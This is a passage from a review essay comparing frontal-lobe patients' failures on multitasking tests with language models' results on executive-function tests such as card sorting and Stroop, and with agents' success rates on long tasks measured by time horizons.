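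The hypothesis therefore predicts two kinds of error: overstaying and failing to act on a plan the person is thinking about. It also predicts that patients will do well when a task keeps attention in one place. Trail Making fits this prediction, since everything a person needs is on the page. Card sorting fits less well, because the person has to keep the current rule in mind while looking at the cards.

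In a 2011 study that Shallice and Cipolotti summarise, Roca and colleagues compared seven frontal patients with damage in area 10 to eight without it. The area 10 group was more impaired on multitasking but less impaired on response inhibition and abstract reasoning. With only 15 patients, however, one or two unusual people could have produced much of the pattern.

The result also fits the 1991 account, as does most of the other evidence for the gateway hypothesis. To separate the two accounts, researchers would need a task that requires people to shift attention between the page and their thoughts but not to carry out a delayed intention. If area 10 patients also failed that task, trouble with delayed intentions could not fully explain their impairment.

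In *Rehabilitation of frontal lobe functions*, Levine, Turner and Stuss give area 10 a broader role. They connect it with humour, self-awareness and understanding other people's minds, and suggest that it integrates emotional and cognitive information. If they are right, trouble with switching tasks is only one consequence of damage to this area.

### Goal lists and fluid intelligence

John Duncan's explanation began with a theory of disorganised behaviour he published in 1986. Levine, Robertson and colleagues (2000), in *Rehabilitation of executive functioning*, describe it as a loop. A person builds a list of goals and subgoals, compares the present situation with the list, chooses an action that should reduce the difference, and compares again. Irrelevant things can also trigger actions, but the list normally keeps those actions in check.

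They give the example of a woman tidying her flat before visitors arrive. She finds an unanswered letter from a friend. An hour later she has written a reply, but the flat is as messy as before and the visitors are about to arrive. Most people do this occasionally. According to Duncan, frontal damage makes such lapses common because it impairs both building and using the list.

Duncan later connected this kind of control with fluid intelligence. He argued that the frontal and parietal regions that underlie it program the rest of the brain to carry out non-automatic tasks. On this view, someone who has lost fluid intelligence may assemble a program with parts missing, and so may understand all six tasks but act as if there were three.

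If a loss of fluid intelligence is the whole explanation, patients should do as well on errands as healthy people with equally low fluid intelligence. Researchers can test this with a statistical adjustment:

adjusted gap = raw gap − (errands lost per point of fluid intelligence × difference in points)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that patients complete three fewer errands than healthy people and score 10 points lower on a test of fluid intelligence. If each point lower predicts 0.1 fewer errands, the difference in fluid intelligence accounts for one of the three errands, and the adjusted gap is two. An adjusted gap of zero would support Duncan's explanation.

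In a 2010 study of 44 frontal patients, Roca and colleagues found that fluid intelligence explained the patients' poor card sorting but not their poor Hayling scores. Adjusting for fluid intelligence also left a deficit on four other tasks. Six patients did particularly badly on those four tasks and the Hayling test, and five of the six had damage on the right. Shallice and Cipolotti report that fluid intelligence also did not explain impairments on the Stroop test or in interpreting proverbs.

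Some of these leftover gaps could come from imperfect measurement. If the fluid intelligence test has a reliability of .8, the adjustment removes only about 80% of the gap it should remove. In the invented example, it would remove 0.8 errands instead of one. Measurement error could therefore leave a small gap even if fluid intelligence explained everything, but a large gap would need another cause.

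Any remaining gap between frontal patients and healthy people on the Hayling test may have little to do with forgotten intentions. The test asks for a word that doesn't fit a sentence, and healthy people soon learn to look round the room and choose an object before they hear the sentence. Patients with frontal damage gave far fewer such answers. In a study of 90 frontal patients, those with damage on the right outer side took more than four times as long as healthy people, made more than three times as many errors, and gave few answers that suggested an effective strategy. These patients seem to have difficulty inventing a strategy, whereas Shallice and Burgess argued that their own patients failed to carry out intentions they already had.

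The multitasking results are also evidence against explaining the disorder purely as a loss of fluid intelligence. Burgess et al. matched healthy controls to the patients on IQ, and Alderman's patients did worse on the errands even after he accounted for current IQ. But many IQ tests include vocabulary and general knowledge, which people can retain when their fluid intelligence declines. A normal total score is therefore weaker evidence of intact fluid intelligence than a normal score on a test of unfamiliar problems.

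Woolgar and colleagues tested Duncan's claim about the brain regions in 80 patients with lesions in the cortex. Patients with more damage in the regions he had identified tended to have lower fluid intelligence, even after the researchers accounted for total damage. Among the 44 patients with purely frontal lesions, the relation was no longer significant once they accounted for frontal damage outside those regions. This weakens the case for the frontal part of the network but doesn't refute it, because a smaller sample can easily miss a real relation, especially if patients with more damage in one part of the lobe also tend to have more in the others.

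### Emotion and the value of the next task

A patient might know it is time to stop doing sums but carry on because the next task doesn't seem worth switching to. This explanation comes from research on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, much of which used the Iowa Gambling Task. The player takes cards one at a time from several decks. Some decks give large wins but larger losses, so the player loses money overall, while others give small wins and smaller losses, so the player gains.

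*Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues, 2018) reviews results from a task in which players choose cards from safer and riskier decks. Healthy players begin to sweat slightly before they choose a card, and they soon move to the safer decks. Researchers detect the sweating as a change in how well the skin conducts electricity. People with ventromedial damage do not show this anticipatory response, and they keep choosing from the risky decks. They seem to rely on the last few outcomes and neglect the overall result.

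On this account, a person thinks of an option, an emotional response marks it as good or bad, and that response influences the choice. Ventromedial damage weakens the emotional response, so distant consequences have too little influence on the choice.

Experiments on delayed rewards support the account. Offered £5 now or £15 in a week, people with ventromedial damage are more likely than others to take the £5. Psychologists often describe such choices with the formula

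present value = amount ÷ (1 + k × delay in days)

where a larger k means that waiting reduces the value faster. Someone with a k of 0.1 values the £15 at about £8.80 and waits. Someone with a k of 0.5 values it at about £3.30 and takes the £5.

This may not explain why patients fail the Six Elements Test. The test is over in 15 minutes, every point counts equally at the end, and the first items of a new task earn more than another sum in the current one. A preference for immediate rewards should encourage people to switch. Neglect of the overall result is a more plausible cause, since a person who thinks only about the current sheet has no reason to notice that three others are blank.

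Failing the gambling test does not prove a loss of emotion either. McCormick and colleagues describe patients with damage to the hippocampus, a structure essential for memory, who also fail to learn which decks are better. These patients fail because they can't learn the details of the game. They show no preference for the risky decks, their skin responses are stronger than normal, and they generally value delayed rewards as healthy people do.

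If undervaluing causes the trouble with errands, patients should sometimes say that they knew it was time to move on and stayed anyway, and a larger reward for switching should help them more than a reminder. The shopping-mall study by Tranel and colleagues can't settle this because, as McCormick and colleagues point out, it doesn't explain why the ventromedial patients left errands unfinished, and they may have been distracted, got lost or forgotten.

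### What the accounts predict about reminders

A reminder can name the neglected task ("now do the pictures"), or it can prompt the person to think about what they are doing. The second kind contains no information about the task, so it can only help someone who still remembers the plan.

| Account | What goes wrong | Effect of a prompt that names no task |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed intention | The stored intention does not come back to mind | Should help |
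| Gateway | Attention does not move between the surroundings and the plan | Should help if the prompt turns attention to the plan |
| Goal list | The person does not compare progress with the list | Should help if the list is complete |
| Fluid intelligence | Parts of the program are missing | Should help little |
| Undervaluing | The next task seems not worth doing | Should help little |

Duncan's work appears twice because its two parts lead to different predictions. A tone could prompt someone to check a list, but it can't raise their fluid intelligence or add a goal that was never on the list.

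### Tones during the Hotel Task

Tom Manly and colleagues suspected that patients become so engaged in what they are doing that they neglect the overall goal. In *Rehabilitation of executive function* (2002), they had ten people with brain injuries do the Hotel Task both with and without brief tones, which were meant to interrupt them and remind them to consider the goal.

The tones did not indicate which job to do next or how long the person had spent on the current one. Yet Levine, Turner and Stuss report that with the tones, the patients performed about as well as healthy people. They describe the timing as random, which matters because evenly spaced tones could have served as a clock.

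The comparison with healthy people is limited by the small number of patients. With ten patients, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, however many healthy people take part, so a smaller gap could have remained. The improvement from one condition to the other is better evidence, because the same patients did both.

The result counts against any explanation in which the plan is missing from memory. It also counts against a pure loss of fluid intelligence, which a tone could not make up for, and against the idea that these patients knew it was time to switch but didn't care. Thinking about the goal may also have made it feel more important, as a defender of the valuation account could argue, but then the patients' ability to value the goal must have been largely intact.

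The benefit from the tones does not favour any one of the three accounts that predicted it. The tones may also have helped simply by making people more alert. Donald Stuss and colleagues have argued that a routine loses activation within seconds unless the brain keeps boosting it, a process they call energisation. In one of their reaction time tasks, patients with damage high on the inner surface of the frontal lobes took 821 milliseconds to respond, compared with 607 for healthy people and 533 to 643 for the other frontal groups. A 1991 study by Deacon and Campbell found that external cues shortened decision times more in people with head injuries than in healthy people, without affecting accuracy.

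Low alertness, like poor motivation, doesn't easily explain why patients keep working on the wrong task, though.

The kind of interruption might also matter. *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* describes a Hotel Task designed to examine this. Participants had nine minutes to divide among three sorting jobs, and the clock faced away from them, so they had to remember to turn it round. In one version, the interruptions redirected attention within the current job, and in the other they drew it to the surroundings. If any break in concentration is enough, both versions should reduce overstaying. If people have to stop thinking about the job itself, only the second version should.

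Manly and colleagues tested people while the tones were playing, so the improvement may not have lasted after the tones stopped. Levine, Turner and Stuss call the tones a prosthetic, which is a fair description because they may help only while in use.

### LG's walk to work

LG, a 56-year-old man, had damage to the ventromedial cortex on both sides after a burst blood vessel. His main complaint was that he couldn't find his way around. Elisa Ciaramelli asked him to walk from the centre of his home town to his workplace. He set off correctly, then turned towards a former workplace, where he had worked for 25 years. When he arrived, he could say where he should have been.

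*Keeping the goal in mind* (Spiers, 2008) reports that LG knew the town's layout well but did very poorly when he had to describe routes between places. In two thirds of his errors, the route ended at a place he knew well from his old job or hobbies.

Ciaramelli then compared several kinds of reminder while he described routes:

| What LG received at intervals | Effect on his route descriptions |
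|---|---|
| The name of his destination | Much better |
| A cue to rehearse the destination himself | Much better |
| A visual stimulus | No improvement |

She found a very similar pattern when LG walked through the town. The cue to rehearse worked without naming the destination, so he must still have had it in memory. The visual stimulus failed, which suggests that an interruption alone was not enough for him and that he wasn't simply drowsy or inattentive.

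This result is compatible with the effect of the tones, because the tones were a signal to think about the goal. That makes them more like LG's cue to rehearse than like a picture that appears for no reason. Apparently, a prompt doesn't have to state the goal as long as the person knows it means "think about your goal".

LG's results fit the 1991 account well. The gateway account can also explain them, if the cue to rehearse turned his attention from the street to his plan. They are harder for the valuation account to explain, even though that account is based on damage like his. If he found his old workplace more attractive than the new one, repeating the new one's name should not have helped so much.

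Spiers favours two causes, a failure to keep the intention in working memory and weaker suppression of old routes. McCormick and colleagues similarly suggest that people with ventromedial damage may fail to start mental reminders at critical points on a route. But LG is a single patient. He also did badly on standard tests of working memory, so he is not a clear case of strategy application disorder, and his trouble may have come from a more general difficulty holding information in mind.

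### Training people to interrupt themselves

Ian Robertson devised Goal Management Training in 1996 to teach patients to prompt themselves, so that they would not need tones or a companion. He based it on Duncan's idea of goal lists. The trainer teaches five steps: stop and think, define the main task, list the steps, learn the steps, and check whether you are doing what you planned. Patients who find that they are not doing what they planned start again.

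Levine and colleagues, including Robertson, tested a short version of this training. They randomly assigned 30 people who had had head injuries three to four years earlier to an hour of the training or an hour of practice at reading and tracing in mirror writing. Everyone did three paper tasks before and after the session. In one of them, proofreading, they studied three instructions, such as "circle the numbers", and then had to follow them from memory.

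| Task | After goal training | After mirror practice |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | Errors about the same | More errors |
| Grouping people by age and sex | Fewer errors | No significant change |
| Answering questions about a seating plan | Fewer errors | Fewer errors, by a similar amount |

The second set of proofreading tasks may have been harder than the first, so making the same number of errors could still mean that the training helped. The improvement on the grouping task is more useful evidence because the trainer had not used that task in the session. It suggests that people had learned something more general than how to do the exercises.

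People in the goal training group also slowed down on proofreading, so they may have made fewer errors because they took more care, not because they managed their goals better. Levine and colleagues reply that many error-prone patients are already abnormally slow and that, in clinical experience, telling patients to slow down doesn't work.

The trial is only indirect evidence about strategy application disorder. Levine and colleagues had not selected participants for disorganised behaviour, and only 13 of the 30 had a visible lesion on a scan soon after the injury. The outcome tasks required people to remember a few rules for a few minutes, but did not require them to divide their time among several jobs. As a group, the participants did badly on a test that required this kind of strategy. On average, 78% of the items they completed were the quick ones that the best strategy favours, compared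 with 90% for 11 healthy people. But Levine and colleagues did not use that test to measure the effect of training. They did not follow the participants up, and did not expect an hour of training to change anyone's daily life.

Levine and colleagues followed one woman for six months. K.F., a 35-year-old graduate, had trouble cooking after a brain infection. Before training, they counted an average of 19 problems per session, such as missing ingredients or steps in the wrong order. Nearly half were repeated checks of the recipe. She then learned the five steps over two sessions and practised them in her own kitchen with a checklist. The problems became significantly less frequent, and the improvement was still present at six months.

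Her diary also showed improvement. She reported difficulty with eight of ten recipes before training, three of ten soon afterwards and one of ten at three months. After training, she had trouble with one of the 14 recipes for which she used the checklist or told herself to "stop and think", and with three of the six for which she used neither. That difference could be chance (p = .06 by an exact test), and she chose when to use the strategies. Some of the improvement may also have been natural recovery, since she began training less than a year after her illness.

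K.F.'s checklist listed every step of a recipe, so it could have helped even if she had no plan in memory. "Stop and think" is more like the tones. Neither made her reliable at everything. Three months after training, she made 36 errors on the grouping task because she failed to apply one of its rules.

Later trials used longer training. In one described by Levine, Turner and Stuss, 49 older adults had four three-hour sessions as part of a larger programme. They improved at simulated tasks such as organising a car pool, and the improvement lasted, but other parts of the programme could have caused the gains. In a trial by van Hooren and colleagues, 67 healthy older people with everyday complaints either took a course that included goal training or waited for it. Those who took the course reported fewer problems and less anxiety but did no better on the Stroop test. They knew they had taken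 the course, which could have influenced their reports.

The most relevant of these trials gave 15 hours of goal training to people with various brain injuries. The comparison group received ordinary group rehabilitation, including advice on diet and saving energy. Goal training improved sustained attention and planning, and the benefit persisted at long-term follow-up. This is better evidence of lasting change than the one-hour trial, but it doesn't show which part of the training worked, because the course by then combined active practice and mindfulness with an emphasis on stopping. Levine, Turner and Stuss report that it also included the tones.

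Their review covers 55 studies of rehabilitation for all kinds of frontal problems, and only nine were randomised controlled trials. Most were case studies, which are more likely to be published when a treatment works.

### Plans and intentions in healthy adults

The reminder experiments suggest that making a plan and carrying it out can fail separately. The three-construct model of Burgess et al. also separates the two, but it was based on patients and older controls doing a desk test. In *Multitasking*, Logie, Trawley and Law examined the model in 153 healthy students doing the Edinburgh Virtual Errands Test.

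The students planned their route with a map and then memorised the list of errands until they could recite all of it, so it is unlikely that they left an errand undone because they had never learned it. They did the errands without the list or the plan. Afterwards they took separate tests of abilities that might affect how well they did.

| Separate test | Ability | Predicted the errands score independently? |
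|---|---|---|
| Recalling lists of words | Retrospective memory | Yes |
| Finding the shortest path through nine points | Planning along the way | Yes |
| Remembering the tilt of letters | Spatial working memory | Yes |
| Remembering the last words of sentences | Verbal working memory | No |
| Cooking a simulated breakfast | Prospective memory | No |

The breakfast result seems to count against the 1991 account, which depends on prospective memory. The breakfast task did not correlate with any of the other measures. But the students may all have had enough prospective memory for eight errands, so differences between them didn't affect how they did. Logie and colleagues suggest another reason, that students who forgot an errand could go back and do it before time ran out. The two tasks also differ, since breakfast depends on timing and most of the errands depend on order.

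Three constructs again fitted the data best: memory, planning and "intent" (carrying out the plan). The original model, in which memory influences the other two, fitted only moderately. The fit improved when Logie and colleagues added an effect of planning on intent, and in the new model memory and planning were only weakly related. They added this effect partly because the software's output suggested it would improve the fit, so some of the improvement may be specific to these students. On one common measure of fit, the new model scored .90, the bottom of the range usually considered acceptable (.90 to .95).

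"Intent" in this model is also broader than remembering to act at the right time. Its measures include how closely the students followed their plans, how long they spent travelling and how well they later recalled what they had done. The model therefore supports a distinction between planning and execution, but it doesn't show that execution succeeds because of delayed intentions.

Students' scores were more strongly related to how closely they followed their plan than to how good the plan was. Scores had a correlation of .32 with following the plan when its quality was held constant, and .16 with its quality when following was held constant. Students who kept to a poor plan still tended to do better than those who changed it on the way. Logie and colleagues suggest that changing a plan disrupts the remaining errands. But students may also change their plan because they are already doing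 badly, for example after getting lost on the second floor and falling behind.

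## Language models on short tests of executive function

An agent's failures over long runs are comparable with those of the two clear cases from 1991 only if the agent also does well on short tests. If it can't follow a change of rule in a short card game, its failure over two hundred steps needs no special explanation.

### Early results with ChatGPT

Loconte, Orrù and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging large language models' "intelligence" with human tools*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 a set of tests that clinicians use to assess prefrontal function. They chose tests with verbal questions and answers and ran them in Italian. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored well above average on some tests and in the impaired range on others. It was poor at planning, recognising absurd statements and working out other people's intentions. Claude 2 had a similar profile,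 and Llama 2 did badly on almost every test. GPT-4 scored in the normal range on every test except planning.

That exception matters here because the planning test was a text version of the Tower of London, a standard test of executive function. Newer models have long since replaced all of these. Researchers have given the newer models card sorting tests, which are easy to adapt because the model needs only a description of some cards and a word of feedback after each choice.

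### Card sorting

Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025), in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, gave a 64-card version to three models and to 30 healthy people aged 20 to 35. The rule changed after ten correct matches in a row. The models either saw pictures of the cards or read descriptions of them, and either answered at once or wrote out their reasoning first. Each model took the test ten times in each of these four conditions.

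| Average number of rules completed | Pictures, answer at once | Text, answer at once | Pictures, reasoning first | Text, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 4.6 |

The healthy people completed 4.7 rules on average, so every model came close to them in the last column and did very badly in the first two. Developers now train many models to reason before they answer, so the columns on the right are the better guide to current agents.

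Hao and colleagues also told the models to act as patients with impaired flexibility, and the models produced matching patterns of error. They think this suggests that the models may have an architecture for switching rules similar to the brain's. That inference is weak, because a model trained on descriptions of frontal patients can imitate their mistakes without having the impairment that causes them.

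In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) tested ten models from 2025 on card sorting and two other tests. The harder version of card sorting had four possible rules, and the rule changed after five correct matches in a row. The score for each rule was five divided by the number of cards the model needed. A model that gets one card wrong at each change and the next five right scores 5/6, or about .83.

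Their second test had the player search for tokens hidden in boxes. Once found, a token moves to a box that has not held it before, so the player has to keep track of which boxes could still hold a token. The harder version has 12 boxes and two kinds of token. The score is the proportion of tokens found, reduced for avoidable mistakes such as reopening a box already known to be empty.

| Harder versions | Cards, text | Cards, pictures | Boxes, text | Boxes, pictures |
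|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 people, shown all their earlier moves | .83 | .81 | .97 | .96 |
| GPT-5 | .82 | .79 | 1.00 | .63 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | .78 | .81 | 1.00 | .79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | .77 | .71 | .87 | under .01 |
| o4-mini | .79 | .28 | .81 | under .01 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | .23 | .07 | .76 | .14 |

Seven of the ten models sorted cards described in text about as well as people did. The other three, all open-weight, scored between .10 and .31. Only four models did about as well as people when the cards were shown as pictures.

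Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people struggle to remember information, whereas models struggle to work with information they already have. GPT-5's errors seem more likely to come from trouble reading the pictures. It scored .63 on the box task with pictures alone but .99 with pictures and text, although the text added no new facts. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 144 guesses per game, and 83 of them were at places where there was no box. A clinician who saw a patient do this would check for poor eyesight before suspecting frontal damage. Gemini 3 Pro's errors fit the researchers' account better, because most were choices of real boxes that it could have ruled out.

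### Two models with opposite strengths

The third test in the battery was Raven's matrices, a standard measure of fluid intelligence in which a person works out the missing piece of a three-by-three pattern. According to an earlier study, people solve about 81% of the picture puzzles, and guessing would give 12.5%. GPT-5 solved 28% of the 140 puzzles and Gemini 3 Pro solved 40%. Qwen3-VL did best of the ten models, with 49%, although it was among the worst at sorting cards.

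Even with pictures throughout, GPT-5 was far better at card sorting and Qwen3-VL was clearly better at the matrices, which is a double dissociation. Interpreting a double dissociation in patients requires assuming that both brains were organised in much the same way before the damage. GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL come from different companies and never had a common starting point, so the contrast may only reflect differences in what each company trained its model to do.

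### Inhibition

Language models do worse on tests of suppressing an automatic response. In *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) found that leading models failed the Stroop test as the list of colour words grew longer. Neuroscience News reports that GPT-4o was 91% accurate on very short lists and 15% accurate on lists of 40 words. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also came close to total failure on longer lists. The models still did well when the word and its colour agreed, so list length can't be the whole explanation.

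Healthy people name nearly all the colours correctly even when the words conflict with them, and they finish 40 words in about a minute or less. So the failure here is on a short test that doesn't require choosing between tasks or remembering to switch. If a model breaks a rule late in a long run, the cause could be a simple weakness of this kind rather than trouble organising its work.

In PsyPost's *Advanced AI models suffer a near total collapse on classic psychology*, Patel says the Stroop test is a fitting test for language models because their success rests on a mechanism called attention. The shared name is little evidence that this mechanism resembles human attention, since in a model, attention is a calculation of how much each earlier piece of text contributes to the next step. The test scores are informative about what the models do either way.

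*Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that language models have strong memory but weak control. It adds that reasoning models often don't fully compensate for the deficits, though they may in future. The good card-sorting scores show that control is not always weak, at least when the model can reason at length about each card.

### When an agent's tools stop working

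Agents often have to notice that something that used to work no longer does. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts card sorting to test this. The agents worked inside a harness, the software that surrounds the model. They handled a series of requests to schedule meetings and had three groups of five tools for finding a free time.

Only one group worked at a time, and a call to either of the others returned only a failure message. After turn 15, the working group changed without notice from A to B. At turn 40, Ye split each run into three copies. B kept working in the first, A started working again in the second, and in the third the agent had to discover that C now worked. The table shows the percentage of turns after the split on which the agent completed the request, averaged over 16 runs.

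| Model | B still works | A works again | C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

Every model did worst when it had to find the group that had never worked before. DeepSeek V4 Pro tended to settle on one group early in a run and stay with it. This resembles perseveration, in which a frontal patient keeps sorting cards by a rule after feedback has shown it to be wrong. GPT-5.5 instead usually called several groups on the same turn, so that one of them was likely to work. Even so, its completion rate fell to 69% when C started working at a later change, after A had come back into use.

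Ye's main score, set-shifting accuracy, heavily penalises GPT-5.5's approach. It multiplies together the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change. An agent that calls all three groups once on every turn therefore scores 1/3 × 1/3, or .11, after two changes, even if it completes every request. GPT-5.5 averaged .14. Nobody had told it to avoid extra calls, so its low score is poor evidence of inflexibility. Ye accepts that calling several groups can be sensible when tools are unreliable, though it takes longer.

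Ye then added an instruction to keep using the tool that had most recently worked and to change groups after a failure. GPT-5.5's average rose to .86, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from .38 to .74. The other two models barely improved. The two stronger models could evidently switch efficiently once they had a policy. But the instruction supplied that policy, whereas the tones in the Hotel Task helped patients without telling them what to do, so the improvement doesn't show that the agents already had a plan and were failing to carry it out.

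The test had no human comparison group, and it is less open-ended than it may look. A simulated user supplied the requests one at a time, so the agent never had to decide which job to do next or when to switch jobs.

### What could make the scores misleading

Card sorting dates from the 1940s, and published descriptions of it are very likely to be in the models' training data. Clinicians have a similar difficulty with a patient who has taken the test before and knows that the rule will change. The instructions in the battery by Haznitrama and colleagues also name the test, tell the model to stick with a rule as long as the rule works, and warn that an error may mean the rule has changed, a warning that examiners in the clinic don't give.

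Hao and colleagues checked for memorisation with a version about alien planetary systems, in which orbits, atmospheres and moons replaced shapes, colours and numbers. The results were much the same, so the models were probably not repeating remembered answers about cards. They could still have learned the general strategy of trying each feature in turn and switching after an error, since the two tests have the same logic. Ye searched the reasoning of two models for signs that they recognised a test, and found explicit references in none of 35,095 passages from DeepSeek V4 Pro and 37 of 44,240 from MiMo-V2.5. However, a model can use a familiar strategy without mentioning where it comes from.

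Small changes of format can also change a model's result. On text versions of Raven's matrices, Claude Sonnet 4 got 56% right when it chose from eight options and 39% when it had to write the answer, while GPT-5 rose from 54% to 61%. Nine people averaged 43% with options and 44% without. Writing out the reasoning improved the models' poor scores in the 2025 card-sorting study, but it significantly lowered scores on the multiple-choice matrices for the four models that could run without it. Scores can also vary as much between identical runs as between formats. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged .41 in three identical runs of the easier picture version of the box search, with a standard deviation of .38.

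Human norms are also hard to apply to models. Clinicians often treat a score below the 5th percentile of healthy people as impaired, because they know from past patients what such a score tends to mean. Nobody has established what it means in a model. Haznitrama and colleagues acknowledge that a test needs to be validated again for each new population. They also compared which conditions were hardest for people and for models. The order of difficulty for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched people's about as well as people's matched one another's, but for the other eight models the agreement was near zero or negative. A model may therefore get the same score as a person while doing the task differently.

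A pass may also reflect little beyond general ability. Across 156 models, a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores on ten ordinary benchmarks, and scores on the battery correlated .86 with general benchmark performance. Patients' card-sorting scores may likewise reflect little beyond general ability.

Finally, the model has the whole record of the test in its context window, which makes a large difference to the box search. When people could see their earlier moves, their average rose from .90 to .98, and those who made errors mostly blamed forgetting. So a model's perfect score on the text version is not evidence of good memory in the human sense. Card sorting is less affected, because the current rule never appears in the record and the player has to infer it. People improved only from .78 to .84 when they could see the history. Ye's agents also kept their full record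 for all 90 turns, whereas an agent on a longer job may have only a summary.

### Whether "intact" is the right word

The best models of 2025 could switch rules from written feedback and keep track of a dozen boxes described in text at least about as well as people. Of the 2026 models, GPT-5.5 usually kept working when its tools changed. The models that took the Stroop test had trouble suppressing an automatic response over a long list. Models also reasoned poorly about pictures, but those results come from 2025 models and may already be out of date. It is unclear how well newer models plan, because none of the later studies described here repeated the Tower of London test that GPT-4 failed.

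It is more accurate to say that a model passes a particular test in a particular format than to call its ability "intact". In the clinic, "intact" implies that an ability survived the injury and will be available in other situations that need it. For example, a patient with normal vision who can sort cards from spoken descriptions should also be able to sort cards he can see. These models had no injury, and o4-mini's score on the same card test fell from .79 to .28 when pictures replaced text.

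A language model's pass on a short test can support a comparison with the patients if the test has the same format as the long task. For an agent that edits code, that means giving the short tests in text, with the same harness and reasoning settings as the long task, and including tests of each part of the job on its own.

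## Whether long-task failure exceeds accumulated small errors

An agent can pass a short test of every part of a job and still fail the whole job. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, is named for the difference between what a model can do in one step and what an agent built on it can reliably finish. Some gap is unavoidable because a longer job has more chances for error. Before comparing the gap with the patients' failures, we need to know how large a gap small errors alone would produce.

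### The constant-error baseline

Suppose a job has n steps and the agent has the same chance h of making a mistake at each one. Mistakes are independent, and a single mistake ruins the job. The agent then succeeds only if it gets every step right:

success over n steps = (1 − h)^n

With an error rate of 1%, success falls like this:

| Steps | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 90% |
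| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 300 | 5% |

The agent was as reliable at step 300 as at step 1, though someone who saw only the first and last rows might think it had broken down somewhere in between.

If an agent has the same probability h of failing at each step, the longest task it completes with success rate s has ln(s) / ln(1 − h) steps. When h is 1%, that is 22 steps for 80% success and 69 for 50%. The 80% length is 0.32 times the 50% length for any h, because ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.32.

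Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to argue that short tests can hide progress. Models that are 99% and 99.9% accurate score almost the same on a single step, but the first has a 50% chance of finishing 69 steps, while the second has the same chance of finishing 693.

Real agents sometimes fix their mistakes. An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps would finish 100 steps 61% of the time if it fixed half of its errors, compared with 37% if it fixed none. In the planning tasks of *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), agents that chose one step at a time rarely recovered from an early mistake, whereas agents that looked ahead recovered no matter when they made their first error.

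### Time horizons and half-lives

METR, a research organisation, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled human takes to do it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve predicts 80% success.

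*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one task has a 25% chance of completing a task twice as long. The 80% horizon should again be 0.32 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon only about a seventieth of it.

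A constant failure rate predicts that a model's 80% horizon will be about a third as long as its 50% horizon. In the early figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that models' 80% horizons were generally a quarter to a sixth as long as their 50% horizons.

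The discrepancy was larger for Claude Opus 4.5. Its 50% horizon on METR's original suite of 170 tasks was 289 minutes. A constant failure rate would put its 80% horizon at about 93 minutes, but METR estimated 27 minutes.

Opus 4.5 did better on long tasks than its record on short ones would predict, which is the opposite of what the patients would lead us to expect. With a constant error rate, 80% success on 27-minute tasks would imply only 9% on 289-minute tasks. METR's curve puts its success rate at that length at about 50%.

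In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k:

success on a task of length t = exp(−(t / λ)^k)

Here λ sets the length scale. The error rate is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for humans. With a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, the 80% horizon depends strongly on k.

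| k | Error rate during the task | Predicted 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Rises | 164 minutes |
| 1 | Constant | 93 minutes |
| 0.6 | Falls | 44 minutes |
| 0.37 | Falls faster | 13 minutes |

METR's 27 minutes lies between the last two rows. Ord had therefore expected Opus 4.5's k to be close to the human value, and was puzzled when the fitted value was similar to those of other agents.

### Why the ratio does not reveal what happens during a run

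A horizon summarises many different tasks, and a mixture of tasks can produce the same ratio even if no error rate changes during a run. The ratio therefore doesn't by itself show that agents make fewer errors as a run goes on.

In an invented example, an agent has a half-life of 24 minutes on a third of tasks and 700 minutes on the rest. At 27 minutes, it succeeds on 46% of the hard tasks and 97% of the easy ones, or 80% overall. At 289 minutes, it fails practically all the hard tasks and succeeds on 75% of the easy ones, or 50% overall. These results match METR's two figures for Opus 4.5, although the example agent's error rate stays constant within each task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

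Tasks of similar length differ widely in how often a model succeeds at them. Among tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every run, six runs of the same task would all have had the same result only about 3% of the time.

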